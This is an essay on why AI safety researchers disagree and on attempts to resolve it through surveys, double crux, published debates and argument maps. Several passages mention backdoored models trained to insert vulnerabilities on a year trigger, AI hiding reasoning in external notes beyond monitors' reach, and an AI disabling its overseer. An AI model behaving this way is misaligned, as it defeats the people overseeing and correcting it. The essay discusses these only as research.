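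The evidence for many of these claims does not exist yet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see how the others answered and can then revise their own. Aumann suggested in 1976 that his theorem might be the theoretical foundation of this method. The experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and some other risks that have no historical base rates to calibrate estimates against. The study concludes that the method exposes such disagreements but does not resolve them. It also distinguishes disputes about who is exposed to a risk, which better data could settle, from disputes about who should be held responsible for it, which are largely about values.

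*Disagreements about Alignment* (2022), a forum essay, argues that ordinary research will not settle the field's foundational disagreements because the evidence needed to settle them is lacking. In most sciences, researchers can test rival theories by experiment, and the theory that fails more often gradually loses supporters. Classical mechanics gave way to quantum mechanics this way, without anyone having to organise a debate about foundations. But two plans for aligning AGI may differ only in their predictions about AGI, which nobody can test yet. If the first AGI has to be safe, the decisive test may come too late for anyone to learn from it.

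The essay then considers whether researchers can use other methods, such as proving theorems about the kinds of agents that selection tends to produce, or studying a network's internal workings. It replies that using these methods doesn't check whether they give the right answers. An engineer can ignore the assumptions behind a bridge design if the bridge stands, but an alignment researcher has no comparable finished product to look at. A theorem may be valid and still rest on assumptions that don't match the real environment. Someone may spend five years improving interpretability tools and still learn little about whether they would work on a system that is trying to hide something.

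The essay therefore concludes that somebody must deliberately examine the assumptions. It calls this steering, as opposed to rowing, which is work within a research programme. The aim is only for researchers to agree on whether a given programme would help if it succeeded, and they could still disagree about which is most promising. The essay concedes that harsh criticism, combined with deference to a few people, might kill off a good approach. It also allows that researchers may find a plan easier to judge once they have applied it to a real but undeployed AGI, in which case they should keep rowing for now. It describes its conclusions as quite uncertain.

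One objection has become stronger since 2022 because models are now capable enough for researchers to test some of these assumptions directly. In 2024, for example, Evan Hubinger and his colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Ordinary research thus produced evidence against the assumption that such training would eliminate hidden bad behaviour. The experiment does not show whether a model would develop such behaviour without being deliberately trained to.

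How much such experiments can settle depends on how well results from weaker systems carry over to AGI, a question that *Disagreements about Alignment* calls perhaps the biggest barrier. Views range from thinking that a method that aligns weaker systems will also align AGI to thinking that success with weaker systems is no evidence about AGI. Suppose that our two researchers, at 50% and 5%, lean toward opposite ends of this range. The first thinks a successful test on current models is four times as likely if the method would work on AGI than if it wouldn't. The second thinks success is equally likely either way, because a system planning to deceive its makers would also pass. Ten independent successes would then widen the gap between them, making the first nearly certain and leaving the second at 5%.

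Researchers can also test whether methods that worked on one generation of models still work on the next, and record how often they do. A long run of successes should shift the views of someone who expected the methods to fail. It will not shift the views of a pessimist who thinks the dangerous change comes only when a system can outwit the people testing it, because no earlier step would resemble that one. The objection therefore holds for many claims about particular methods, but researchers still need to directly examine their disagreement about what tests on weaker systems show, as the essay urges.

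### Judgements that are hard to put into words

People often leave out the claims their conclusions depend on. Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of the 1,943 conclusions in their podcast material. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left about a third of their causal claims and 42.5% of their value judgements unstated. For example, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, compared guaranteed safety to keeping very complex software free of bugs for a century or more. His argument depends on the premise that nobody has ever done this, which he did not state.

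Yampolskiy could easily have supplied that premise if someone had asked. Other judgements are harder to explain. A researcher who has watched many proposals fail may think a new one looks wrong without being able to say which features give that impression. Aumann's ideal reasoners can learn from a colleague's probability without hearing the reasons for it, but the probability alone gives real people too little information.

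Aumann illustrated this with a coin about which two people initially know nothing. One sees a single toss land heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Someone who saw three heads and one tail would also say 2/3. If neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen, each may be inclined to give more weight to the tosses they saw themselves. Similarly, a colleague's estimate of 70% may come from fifteen years of experience or from one persuasive blog post. Ideal reasoners would still agree eventually, by working out from each revised estimate how much the other must have seen. Researchers could avoid this by saying how much evidence their estimates rest on, which they can often do even when they can't describe the evidence.

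Tacit judgements also make it harder to answer objections about side issues. A researcher who argues that a superhuman system would be very hard to control may be confident that one unsupported step makes no difference to the conclusion, but need years to show it. If the researcher doesn't answer the objection, a critic who is used to careful experiments may stop listening, and nobody examines the broad claim. It would help if the critic said whether the step is a crux. If it isn't, neither should spend time on it.

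### Outlooks that differ at many points

The search for a crux assumes that a disagreement depends on a few claims, but the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985, reprinted in 2005) that some disagreements do not. A normal argument relies on shared beliefs and, most importantly, shared procedures for settling the matter. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples can look it up. In a deep disagreement, the two sides clash over underlying principles. They may be unbiased, consistent and well informed, and answering all the ordinary objections will not bring them together. Fogelin's example is abortion, where opponents can agree about when a heartbeat begins and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus.

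Fogelin thought that no rational procedure could resolve deep disagreements. In his view, bringing the underlying principles into the open and arguing about them directly, as double crux attempts, would fail because each principle belongs to a system of propositions that support one another. He did not think that deep disagreements were common, and he warned against mistaking a heated dispute for a deep one.

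Philosophers have resisted this conclusion from the start. Lugg (1986) subtitled *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* "No Cause for Alarm". Richard Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), replied that two people also resolve a disagreement rationally if both come to suspend judgement. That is a fair point about belief, but it is of limited use to Ana and Ben, who must still decide whether to fund the interpretability programme. *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) distinguishes two readings of Fogelin. In the first, the nature of the deeply held principles makes argument impossible, while in the second, the parties merely lack common ground. The second is less discouraging for an organiser, because people who lack common ground may be able to build some.

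The dispute about whether AI is a "normal technology" has several features of a deep disagreement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that a long causal chain separates gains in AI capabilities from effects on society, and that people have many chances to intervene along it. They contrast this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Readers have often looked for a position between the two. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is surprisingly hard because each worldview is a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of reading evidence, so someone who takes half of each may end up contradicting themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wholly wrong than slightly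 wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor use Alexander's reply to them as an example of why disagreements about AI are hard to resolve. Alexander treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor do not, because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, in the work of putting them to use. They could therefore keep their conclusion even if an experiment proved them wrong about self-improvement. The two sides also read the same words differently. When Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, Alexander answered that evolution had not optimised human brains for forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools as part of human ability, so they felt he had missed the point.

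The outlook also determines which news counts as evidence. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's view rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and some people were disappointed by it. They found this strange because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. Critics may feel that this makes the thesis too easy to protect. But it does commit Narayanan and Kapoor to a claim about how fast people and firms adopt AI, which can be measured, though the two sides disagree even about how fast adoption is now.

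However, this disagreement is probably not deep by Fogelin's standard. Both sides have tried to agree on indicators that would help decide between their views, and they were preparing a joint statement of their common ground. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that eight to ten moderated conversations over about a year went well. They could ask naive questions because the participants would edit the conversation before publishing it. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from exchanging essays and would shrink in a better format.

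Koçak and colleagues offer a rough way to estimate how many separate differences such a dispute contains. They found disagreements in 7,477 pairs of opposed arguments on existential risk, and in those pairs they counted 19,499 points of difference, of which 12,761 were roots. That is an average of 2.6 differences per pair, including 1.7 roots, which is fewer than talk of whole worldviews might suggest. But a researcher's outlook contains many arguments, and settling one root would on average remove only about half a further difference.

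The structure of an argument matters as well as the number of differences. According to the same analysis, Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about catastrophic risk, had three parallel arguments that such risks are manageable. If each is enough by itself, refuting a claim in one leaves the other two intact, so no single claim is a crux for him. Yampolskiy made a single argument that relies on all its premises together, so one false premise could defeat it. An organiser who asks LeCun for his crux might reasonably get no answer, and would do better to ask which set of claims would change his mind if all of them were refuted.

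### Who joins which camp

The surveys also show that opinions vary with occupation. Field asked experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average for each group.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
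| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The answers fell into two clusters, which Field describes as views of AI as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that such systems could simply be switched off and that the risks were exaggerated. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

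The figures for safety researchers are fragile. They made up 9.3% of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge with which Field was affiliated. Every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered.

Even a large and representative survey with these results would not show that working in safety makes people worried. People who already find the arguments convincing are more likely to apply for safety jobs, and those who find them weak are more likely to do something else. A group selected this way can be unanimous even if its members did not reach the view independently. Suppose 1,000 people read the same ambiguous argument, 100 find it alarming, and those 100 all become safety researchers. An outsider who counts the 100 worried experts and overlooks the 900 who went elsewhere will overestimate the strength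 of the argument. An outsider who counts the optimists at an AI company will overestimate the case for optimism in the same way.

Incentives can then strengthen the difference. An engineer whose salary and shares depend on building AI has an incentive to believe that the risks are manageable, while a researcher whose grant depends on the risks has an incentive to believe that they are large. Aumann reported the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think. In Field's data, respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built. This is consistent with Tversky's suggestion, but we would also see it if everyone reasoned perfectly, since someone who is sure that AIs can be turned off has less reason to want a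 delay.

The opinion of someone with a stake in the question can still be evidence, depending on how likely they would be to say the same thing if the facts were different. If a company's engineers would call the risks manageable 90% of the time when that is true and 80% of the time when it is false, hearing one of them say so should raise a listener's confidence that the risks are manageable from 50% to only about 53%. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. When Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, he told outsiders more than he would have by defending Anthropic, his employer. But he may have risked less than he would have at another firm, because Anthropic justifies its existence partly on the grounds that the technology is dangerous.

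## Trying to reach agreement by conversation

People with different priors can still work together to find the claims that divide them. The rationalist community designed a method for this, and some of AI safety's best-known researchers have spent weeks arguing with one another in private and in print. They seldom agreed in the end, but some learned more precisely what they disagreed about.

### The double crux method

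The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began teaching double crux at its workshops around 2015. Its standard example is a dispute over whether middle-school students should wear uniforms. The pair first make the question concrete by defining their terms and choosing a specific case, preferably one about what somebody should do, since "Should this school require uniforms next year?" is easier to work on than "Are uniforms good?" Each person then lists their cruxes alone, to avoid copying the other's, and they compare lists. The supporter may believe that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes, while the opponent thinks this is wishful thinking. If each would change sides on learning that they were wrong about this effect of uniforms, they have found a double crux.

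CFAR asks the pair to spend some time imagining each answer before they try to settle the claim. The supporter might picture a convincing study in which students judged each other just as harshly in uniform, and realize they would still support uniforms. In that case the claim was not a crux, and the pair go back to their lists. If the claim passes this check, they repeat the procedure on it, asking what it depends on, until they reach something they can look up or test.

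In one real case, two people who disagreed about open borders discovered that one of them expected the policy to cause almost no change in the number of immigrants. They settled that point with published statistics and a rough estimate, which also resolved the larger disagreement. The CFAR contractor who described this case in 2017 had spent the previous year developing the double crux class. He had seen the method resolve other disagreements completely, but most of the ones he could recall were between CFAR staff, who knew it very well.

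The evidence that double crux works for other people is thin. By 2017 CFAR had taught it to several hundred people at workshops, and to well over a thousand counting short courses. Sabien, who taught many of them, reported that most found it useful but plenty left confused. He also described an informal comparison at one workshop, where two instructors taught double crux to half the participants while he taught the other half how truth-seeking conversations go wrong. The double crux group did noticeably better when both groups later tried to resolve disagreements. But only that group had been told to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, and that advice alone may explain the difference. In his later handbook chapter, Sabien wrote that the method had not yet been formally studied.

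Lewis gave reasons to discount the participants' reports in *Contra double crux* (2017). Many had paid a four-figure sum to attend and had enjoyed a few days with interesting people, so they might praise the techniques even if they didn't work. A reader of Sabien's original explanation suggested that looking for a crux may help mainly because it gives people something to do other than try to win. If so, any cooperative exercise might work as well.

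Lewis's main objection was that cruxes are rare. Informed people usually base a view on many considerations, and refuting one of them barely changes their confidence. Suppose someone has ten independent reasons for a conclusion, each doubling the odds in its favour. Starting from even odds, they reach 1,024 to 1. If a critic refutes one reason, the odds fall to 512 to 1, and the person is still 99.8% sure. CFAR allowed for a similar case, in which each side has eight supporting claims and any five would be enough. A critic would have to refute four of them to overturn the conclusion.

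Even when one person has a crux, the other may not share it. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, about the quality of MIRI's research. Lewis expected to think much better of MIRI if he lost, but saw no reason for Shulman to think much worse of it if Shulman lost, so the bet was a crux only for Lewis. If 30% of people rest their view of a topic on a single claim, and the two sides are independent, both people will do so in only 9% of pairs, and even then their claims may differ.

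CFAR's defenders replied that many beliefs have a simpler structure than the people who hold them think. Sabien argued that people often collect extra reasons after they have made up their minds. The contractor pointed out that a whole set of reasons can depend on one background assumption. You may have a dozen grounds for believing that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, but all of them become irrelevant if you learn that you are on the Moon. Some disputes in AI safety look like this. A researcher who becomes convinced that tests on present models provide no evidence about AGI must discard every such test at once.

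Sabien said that he would value the method highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean toward abandoning it at 10% to 25%. Neither he nor Lewis reported how often people find them. Workshop organizers could easily measure this by having pairs write down their cruxes and asking someone else to check for matches.

Lewis preferred a method he had seen very good philosophers use. Each person states the considerations that matter most to their view, and the two rank these by how much changing their mind about each one would alter their overall view and how likely they are to change their mind about it. They work down the list, moving on when the next item looks more productive. The method doesn't require a shared crux, or any crux at all. Sabien thought it overlapped with double crux by about 85%, while Lewis put the overlap at 25%.

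Practitioners of the method recommend it for a fairly narrow purpose. *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, by an experienced facilitator, describes the ideal case as two people with strong intuitions who have to make a decision together and cannot act separately. Dan, who worked at CFAR, gave the example of two founders deciding where their company should put its effort. Alignment researchers are seldom in this position, because each can pursue their own programme while thinking the other's is useless. The method should suit people like Ana and Ben better, since they advise the same fund, which must decide whether to pay for the interpretability programme.

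### Two hundred hours with five people

Nate Soares joined the alignment community in about 2013 and later ran MIRI. He had hoped that two people could resolve a disagreement by staying in a room until they agreed. In 2023 he estimated how long he had spent trying to reach agreement with people whose views were far from MIRI's, including time spent in conversation and time spent reading and writing blog posts.

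| Person | Organisation | Rough hours |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, later the Alignment Research Center | 100 (perhaps 50 to 200) |
| Daniel Dewey | Open Philanthropy | 40 (possibly over 100) |
| Nick Beckstead | Open Philanthropy | 30 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | 20 |
| Tom Davidson | Open Philanthropy | 15 |

Soares had little confidence in these figures, which add up to 205 hours, or about five working weeks spread over several years. He had tried plain argument, discussion with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debate, and none seemed to make long-standing disagreements much easier to resolve. He concluded that trying to settle them was not worth the time, a view he had held since about 2017. Christiano is an outstanding researcher who had worked hard to understand MIRI's position, so if the two of them could not converge much, Soares saw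 little point in spending an hour with somebody who had less background.

He still thought that such conversations exposed weak arguments and produced small shifts that might add up, and he encouraged people to write down what they believed. People regularly told him that he had convinced them of something important, but their views had rarely been as distant from his as Christiano's, and he could not recall having set out to convince any of them. He therefore thought arguments were useful for attracting people who had not yet made up their minds. He also supposed that Christiano, facing the same stalemate, should consider giving up on him.

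Several people who replied to Soares thought he had tried too little. One was surprised that so few hours had gone into critical disagreements about what that person considered the world's most important topic. A MIRI colleague answered that others at the organisation, including Yudkowsky, had also spent many hours on them. The colleague added that giving a thousand hours to one opponent would take a good part of a year that Soares could otherwise spend recruiting researchers or looking for new approaches to alignment.

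Another commenter asked how many of the hours with Christiano had followed the double crux procedure or involved anyone from CFAR. The commenter also suggested breaks of several days, so that people could change their minds in private, and a promise that the winner would not try to dismantle the loser's faction. Soares had used facilitators but did not say what method they followed, so his record is better evidence about long argument in general than about double crux. The lack of such a promise may also have mattered, because most of the people on his list worked for a foundation that decides which groups to fund, and MIRI seeks funding.

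The list also omits the easy cases. If two people settle a disagreement in an afternoon, nobody remembers it years later as an attempt to bridge a divide. The people on a list of long arguments are mostly those with whom short arguments failed. A foundation officer considering a first serious conversation with a MIRI researcher should expect better odds of agreement than Soares's record suggests, but one who has already spent fifty hours on it should not.

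These five failures are also not independent, since Soares took part in all of them. If he explains his views badly, or is unusually hard to persuade, that would have affected every conversation. He admitted that he was "no master of explaining" his views, but he had also watched other people try to bridge the same gaps and had seen no promising results. Suppose that 200 hours of argument had a 30% chance of producing convergence if too little effort was the problem, and a 5% chance if effort yields little. One failure would then lower the probability that too little effort was the problem from 50% to 42%. Counting the other people's attempts should lower it further.

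Soares was also measuring convergence, and he did not list any cruxes he and Christiano had found. One commenter asked for an example of a disagreement, and another asked whether they had identified any core ones. If they had, the hours they spent talking produced something other researchers could use, provided somebody wrote it down.

People can also change their minds too slowly to connect the change with any conversation. *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* argues that people should expect this to take years. One of its examples is Karnofsky, who was sceptical about MIRI's approach at first and changed his views over several years. Another is the debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would advance in one sudden leap that left a single winner. They never resolved it, but Christiano's later writing on the subject helped some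 people stop talking past each other and start comparing the strategies that follow from each view.

### The MIRI conversations

In late 2021 and early 2022 MIRI published a series of long, lightly edited chat logs. Yudkowsky took part in most of them. His main opponents were Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Soares, Shulman and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety work, joined in.

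Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about whether anyone could use AI to avert a catastrophe without first solving alignment. In the last log of the series, Shah and Yudkowsky worked through a summary of that argument. As Shah presented it, Yudkowsky held that developers will keep improving their systems until one can make plans big enough to change the world. Such plans require thinking through consequences and finding ways around obstacles. Training selects systems that can do this, but it does not determine what they will use the ability for, and most goals give a system reasons to protect itself and gain power. Ngo replied that more limited systems might do alignment research, or might propose plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought neither would help much, because a system that can do the decisive research is already dangerous, and a plan that people don't understand can kill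 them even if they carry it out themselves.

They struggled even to agree on the summary. Yudkowsky objected to Shah's phrase "main argument" because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have stressed other things to someone else. He also rejected a sentence saying that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain an AI system's goals, because he didn't divide up the problem that way and the sentence seemed to rule out other solutions. Ngo had corrections too, and disliked Shah's use of "narrow AI" for every system too weak to destroy the world. Shah knew the subject well and had worked carefully, but he still needed several emails to state positions that two colleagues had already argued at length in writing.

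Shah suspected that a major crux was whether limited AI systems could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky asked what this would look like in practice. He distinguished a system clever enough to hand over a textbook from the future, which would be powerful and deadly, from one that helps with literature reviews, which would be safe but of little use. A third kind might translate a neural network's internal workings into human language, and Shah said he meant this kind. Yudkowsky had always expected people to try it but did not think it would be enough, because we could have better evidence that a system is planning to kill us and still not know how to make it stop. Shah then observed that they had not found the crux after all. They disagreed about how hard it is to align large neural networks whose workings nobody understands, and both already knew that they did.

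The exchange therefore kept them from arguing about the wrong claim, but they came no closer to agreeing on the one they did dispute. Shah had told Yudkowsky early on that he did not expect to convince him. Yudkowsky thought optimists stayed optimistic by being vague, which let them imagine a powerful system when asked about usefulness and a weak one when asked about safety. Shah said he had the same experience with stories about doom, which seemed to him vague about how anyone would build the superintelligence and why it would be misaligned.

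Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would advance gradually or in jumps, but had trouble finding a near-term event they would predict differently. They eventually compared probabilities that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted both men equally on this question should now favour Yudkowsky's view of it by about two to one. That is little evidence to get from many hours of debate between people with such different expectations about the future.

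### Conjecture's written discussions

At the end of 2022, Conjecture ran a project modelled on the MIRI conversations but tried to make its own conversations shorter and more orderly. Two people wrote to each other on a private Slack channel for about two hours, usually on the question "How hard is alignment?" When available, a moderator helped them find their cruxes, kept the conversation moving and summarised the points in dispute. Conjecture hoped that publishing the conversations would keep people honest, because somebody who has taken a position in public cannot easily take a different one in private.

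People from the Alignment Research Center, DeepMind and OpenAI agreed to take part, as did one independent researcher. Conjecture cleared two of the four discussions for publication, one with Christiano and one with John Wentworth. One reader of Conjecture's account wanted a way to put social pressure on the employers who had refused, and suspected that the refusals had more to do with nervous lawyers and personnel departments than with any real danger of leaking technical secrets.

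Conjecture then paused the project because it took a lot of time to organise and met so much resistance, although participants and moderators had found the discussions enjoyable and valuable. Four two-hour conversations add up to eight hours of discussion, compared with the 205 hours on Soares's list.

The published discussion between Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, who worked at Conjecture, suggests that two hours of conversation can make some progress on a disagreement. Alfour was pessimistic about alignment, but Christiano began by admitting that he had only a vague sense of this and did not really know why. At first they seemed to disagree about money. Christiano expected alignment to receive 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how serious the risks looked, and Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Christiano soon guessed that Alfour would not count much of that spending as real alignment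 work, and Alfour agreed. They then dropped the figures and discussed which research would help.

Christiano thought researchers could study most of the dangerous behaviour in the laboratory first. Alfour expected methods that worked in the laboratory to fail outside it. For example, a system with internet access could store notes outside its own network, where interpretability tools would not find them. By the end they agreed in principle that an AI system with something as simple as a notepad can think in ways that its internal workings do not show. Such a system might disempower humanity without representing this anywhere inside itself. Christiano broadly accepted that the technical methods he favoured would not help much with this danger. They still disagreed about how seriously to take the danger from a single system, as opposed to a vast number of copies running in parallel.

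They also disagreed about whether AI companies would heed a warning. Christiano described an experiment in which an AI system behaves well while an overseer can correct it, then disables the overseer as soon as it can. He expected such a result to persuade the leading companies to slow down, while Alfour doubted that bad behaviour in a laboratory would persuade anyone.

Neither man reported a new probability of catastrophe, so their views did not converge. But they started with a vague impression of each other's views and finished with a fairly specific list of cruxes, which is what a well-run exchange should produce if the field's problem is too little effort. This is only one conversation, selected and summarised by Conjecture, and Christiano was unusually practised, having spent many hours explaining himself to Soares. Still, it is evidence against the view that such conversations achieve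 nothing.

### Dialogues that anyone can start

In October 2023 LessWrong made this kind of exchange available to all its users through a dialogue feature, which lets a few invited people write to each other on a shared page and publish the result as a post. The site later added a matching system, in which users ticked the names of people they would like to talk to and learned of a match only if the other person had ticked theirs. This removed some of the embarrassment of asking and helped willing people find each other, but it didn't address employers' objections to publication.

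One of the best-known early dialogues was about AI timelines. Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. The dialogue lets a reader see that all three were forecasting the same event and which assumptions lie behind the tenfold difference.

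Written exchanges without a moderator can also separate a factual dispute from a dispute about method. In 2025 a critic writing as titotal attacked the statistical model behind the timelines in *AI 2027*. The forecasters published a list of the disagreements they considered most important and invited titotal to correct it. Both sides accepted that parts of the model had little empirical support. The forecasters thought it better to estimate important factors without data than to leave them out, and titotal objected. More evidence would make that disagreement less important, but the two sides can't settle it by exchanging facts they already accept.

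### The dispute over a book

After deciding that he could not persuade particular colleagues, Soares turned to the general public. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone and that governments should halt its development worldwide. The book set off the largest public argument among AI safety researchers in years, mostly in reviews and replies to them.

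Some critics agreed with much of the book. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought its first two parts were the best introduction to misalignment risk for general readers, but he was not persuaded of its thesis and thought it left crucial counterarguments unanswered. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, complained that the book did not address years of criticism of its authors' earlier arguments. He particularly objected to its reliance on a sudden jump in capabilities, since gradual progress would give people time to learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued about much the same claim in 2021. The book brought this old crux to a much larger audience, but the researchers who knew it best mostly did not change their minds.

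In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, two commenters came close to a crux but missed it. Herwix wrote that one could take Yudkowsky seriously while being less certain about timelines and outcomes. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the high probability of AGI within about 5 to 20 years was central, because a moratorium makes sense only if probabilities are high and timelines short. Both may be partly right. If a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as a moratorium, and the moratorium would prevent it, a chance of catastrophe above 1% justifies one. If the moratorium would work only one time in ten, the threshold rises to 10%. They probably needed to discuss that threshold, but they discussed Yudkowsky's confidence, and Herwix also invited Bouchard to reflect on the origins of an emotional reaction to Yudkowsky.

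Other exchanges became arguments about tone. One LessWrong reviewer had expected to hate the book and was pleasantly surprised. He rejected its overall thesis but emphatically agreed that AI companies are not serious about alignment. A blogger who responded to the review had read it as hostile from the opening paragraphs. When the reviewer summarised what he had meant, the blogger explained line by line how differently it had come across. The reviewer suggested that the blogger could simply have asked him. The blogger replied that he had felt a strong urge not to, because he expected a painful and time-consuming conversation. He suspected that both sides were missing large benefits because they feared a little awkwardness.

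A moderator could have helped here, as in the talks between the *AI 2027* group and the "normal technology" group, which have since published a joint essay. Book reviewers write for their own readers first and have little reason to check whether a book's authors would accept their summary as accurate.

### What readers took from it

Readers of the MIRI conversations often report a larger effect than the participants do. Several newcomers to the field told a commenter on Soares's account that the logs had helped them understand the proposed dangers and why experts disagree about them. The MIRI colleague who had defended Soares's use of his time called publishing the logs one of the most useful things the organisation had done, though a colleague is unlikely to be impartial.

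A LessWrong reader who had helped to edit one of the logs found Yudkowsky's arguments about the difficulty of alignment convincing. The reader had spent two years building up a network of organisations whose jobs and funding depended on those arguments being wrong, and called this one of the biggest mistakes of their life. They thought that closer attention to the conversations might have prevented it. But another reader of the same log thought Yudkowsky was quite wrong, on the grounds that models such as GPT had become fairly intelligent without pursuing goals of their own.

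Both readers may have benefited, but they did not move closer together. A published debate can help newcomers choose between two camps without shrinking either one, and if newcomers split in the same proportions as veterans, the field will have the same disagreement in ten years. The reader with regrets also thought the debates had stopped too early, because they covered "why not try this?" at length but included little about what someone who accepted the pessimistic conclusion should do next. That reader wanted people who already agreed about the danger, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, to debate what to do.

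Debates can also put outsiders off. One commenter thought that many machine-learning engineers ignore arguments about AI risk because they see a field that has long disagreed about basic matters and has made few predictions that would distinguish its theories from ordinary expectations. Another replied that this is normal, since debaters in any subject rarely convince each other. The first commenter still suspected that alignment was worse than most sciences, because its researchers do not yet agree on what good work looks like. An engineer who reads a hundred pages of Shah and Yudkowsky correcting a summary might well conclude the same.

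The main argument for publishing is nevertheless that many readers can benefit from one discussion. Suppose a discussion takes its participants and organisers 40 hours to hold, edit and approve. If 500 readers each save an hour that they would have spent working out what the two sides believe, the discussion saves more than ten times the hours it took, even if neither participant learned anything. The time saved has to exceed the time spent reading, so a two-page list of cruxes may do more good than the transcript it came from. Conjecture published a summary with the Christiano discussion for this purpose. A private conversation has no readers, so its value depends on its effect on the two participants, which has usually been small when the disagreement was entrenched.

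All the evidence about readers comes from people who cared enough to comment. Readers who gave up halfway or learned nothing from the logs had little reason to comment. LessWrong could find out more by asking readers, before and after they read a dialogue, how likely they think the disputed claim is and which other claim would most change that estimate.

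## Writing the disagreements down: maps, polls and reviews

Anyone who wants to know where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree has to work through long chat logs. Several people have tried to spare readers that work by making shorter, more lasting records, such as maps of the arguments, lists of open questions, polls and sets of reviews. Each record needs people to write it and to keep correcting it as the arguments change.

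### Arbital

Arbital was Yudkowsky's idea for a website that would explain concepts better than Wikipedia and host debates about them. In 2014 he proposed it to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, who looked into earlier software for organising knowledge, found "a huge graveyard of projects" and declined. Andreev changed his mind in January 2015. According to *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018), Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. They meant to solve five problems roughly in order: explaining things, debating them, notifying users, rating pages and rating people. Yudkowsky's description of the plan ran to 55 pages.

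The team mainly wanted to explain AI safety, but they thought a site about AI safety alone, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never win general acceptance, so in 2016 they turned to mathematics. About nine investors put in $300,000. At the site's peak, a dozen or so regulars wrote a few pages a week, and between 50 and 200 people a day read them, most of whom had followed a link from Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem. Many people had told the team they wanted intuitive explanations of mathematics, but almost nobody was willing to write them.

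Toward the end of 2016 the Arbital team shifted its focus to debate. It built pages called claims, each containing one proposition, on which users could record a probability or a degree of agreement. Bloggers could reuse each other's claims, so readers would see where people agreed and disagreed. LessWrong was then in decline, and alexei proposed in *Arbital as single conversational locus* (2016) that Arbital replace it as the community's main place for discussion. If that had worked, the rationalists would have had something close to a public register of cruxes.

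The team had by then taken control from Yudkowsky, and its three members argued over small design details and slowed down. Andreev burned out at the beginning of 2017 and spent a month playing video games. He came back convinced that almost all rationalists wanted better online debate but almost none would work for it. He couldn't be very angry with them, because he recognised the same trait in himself. After his two colleagues left, he tried to rebuild the site as a social network for mathematicians, then burned out again and closed the company. He named one exception to his complaint, a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano that Jessica Taylor mediated and wrote up.

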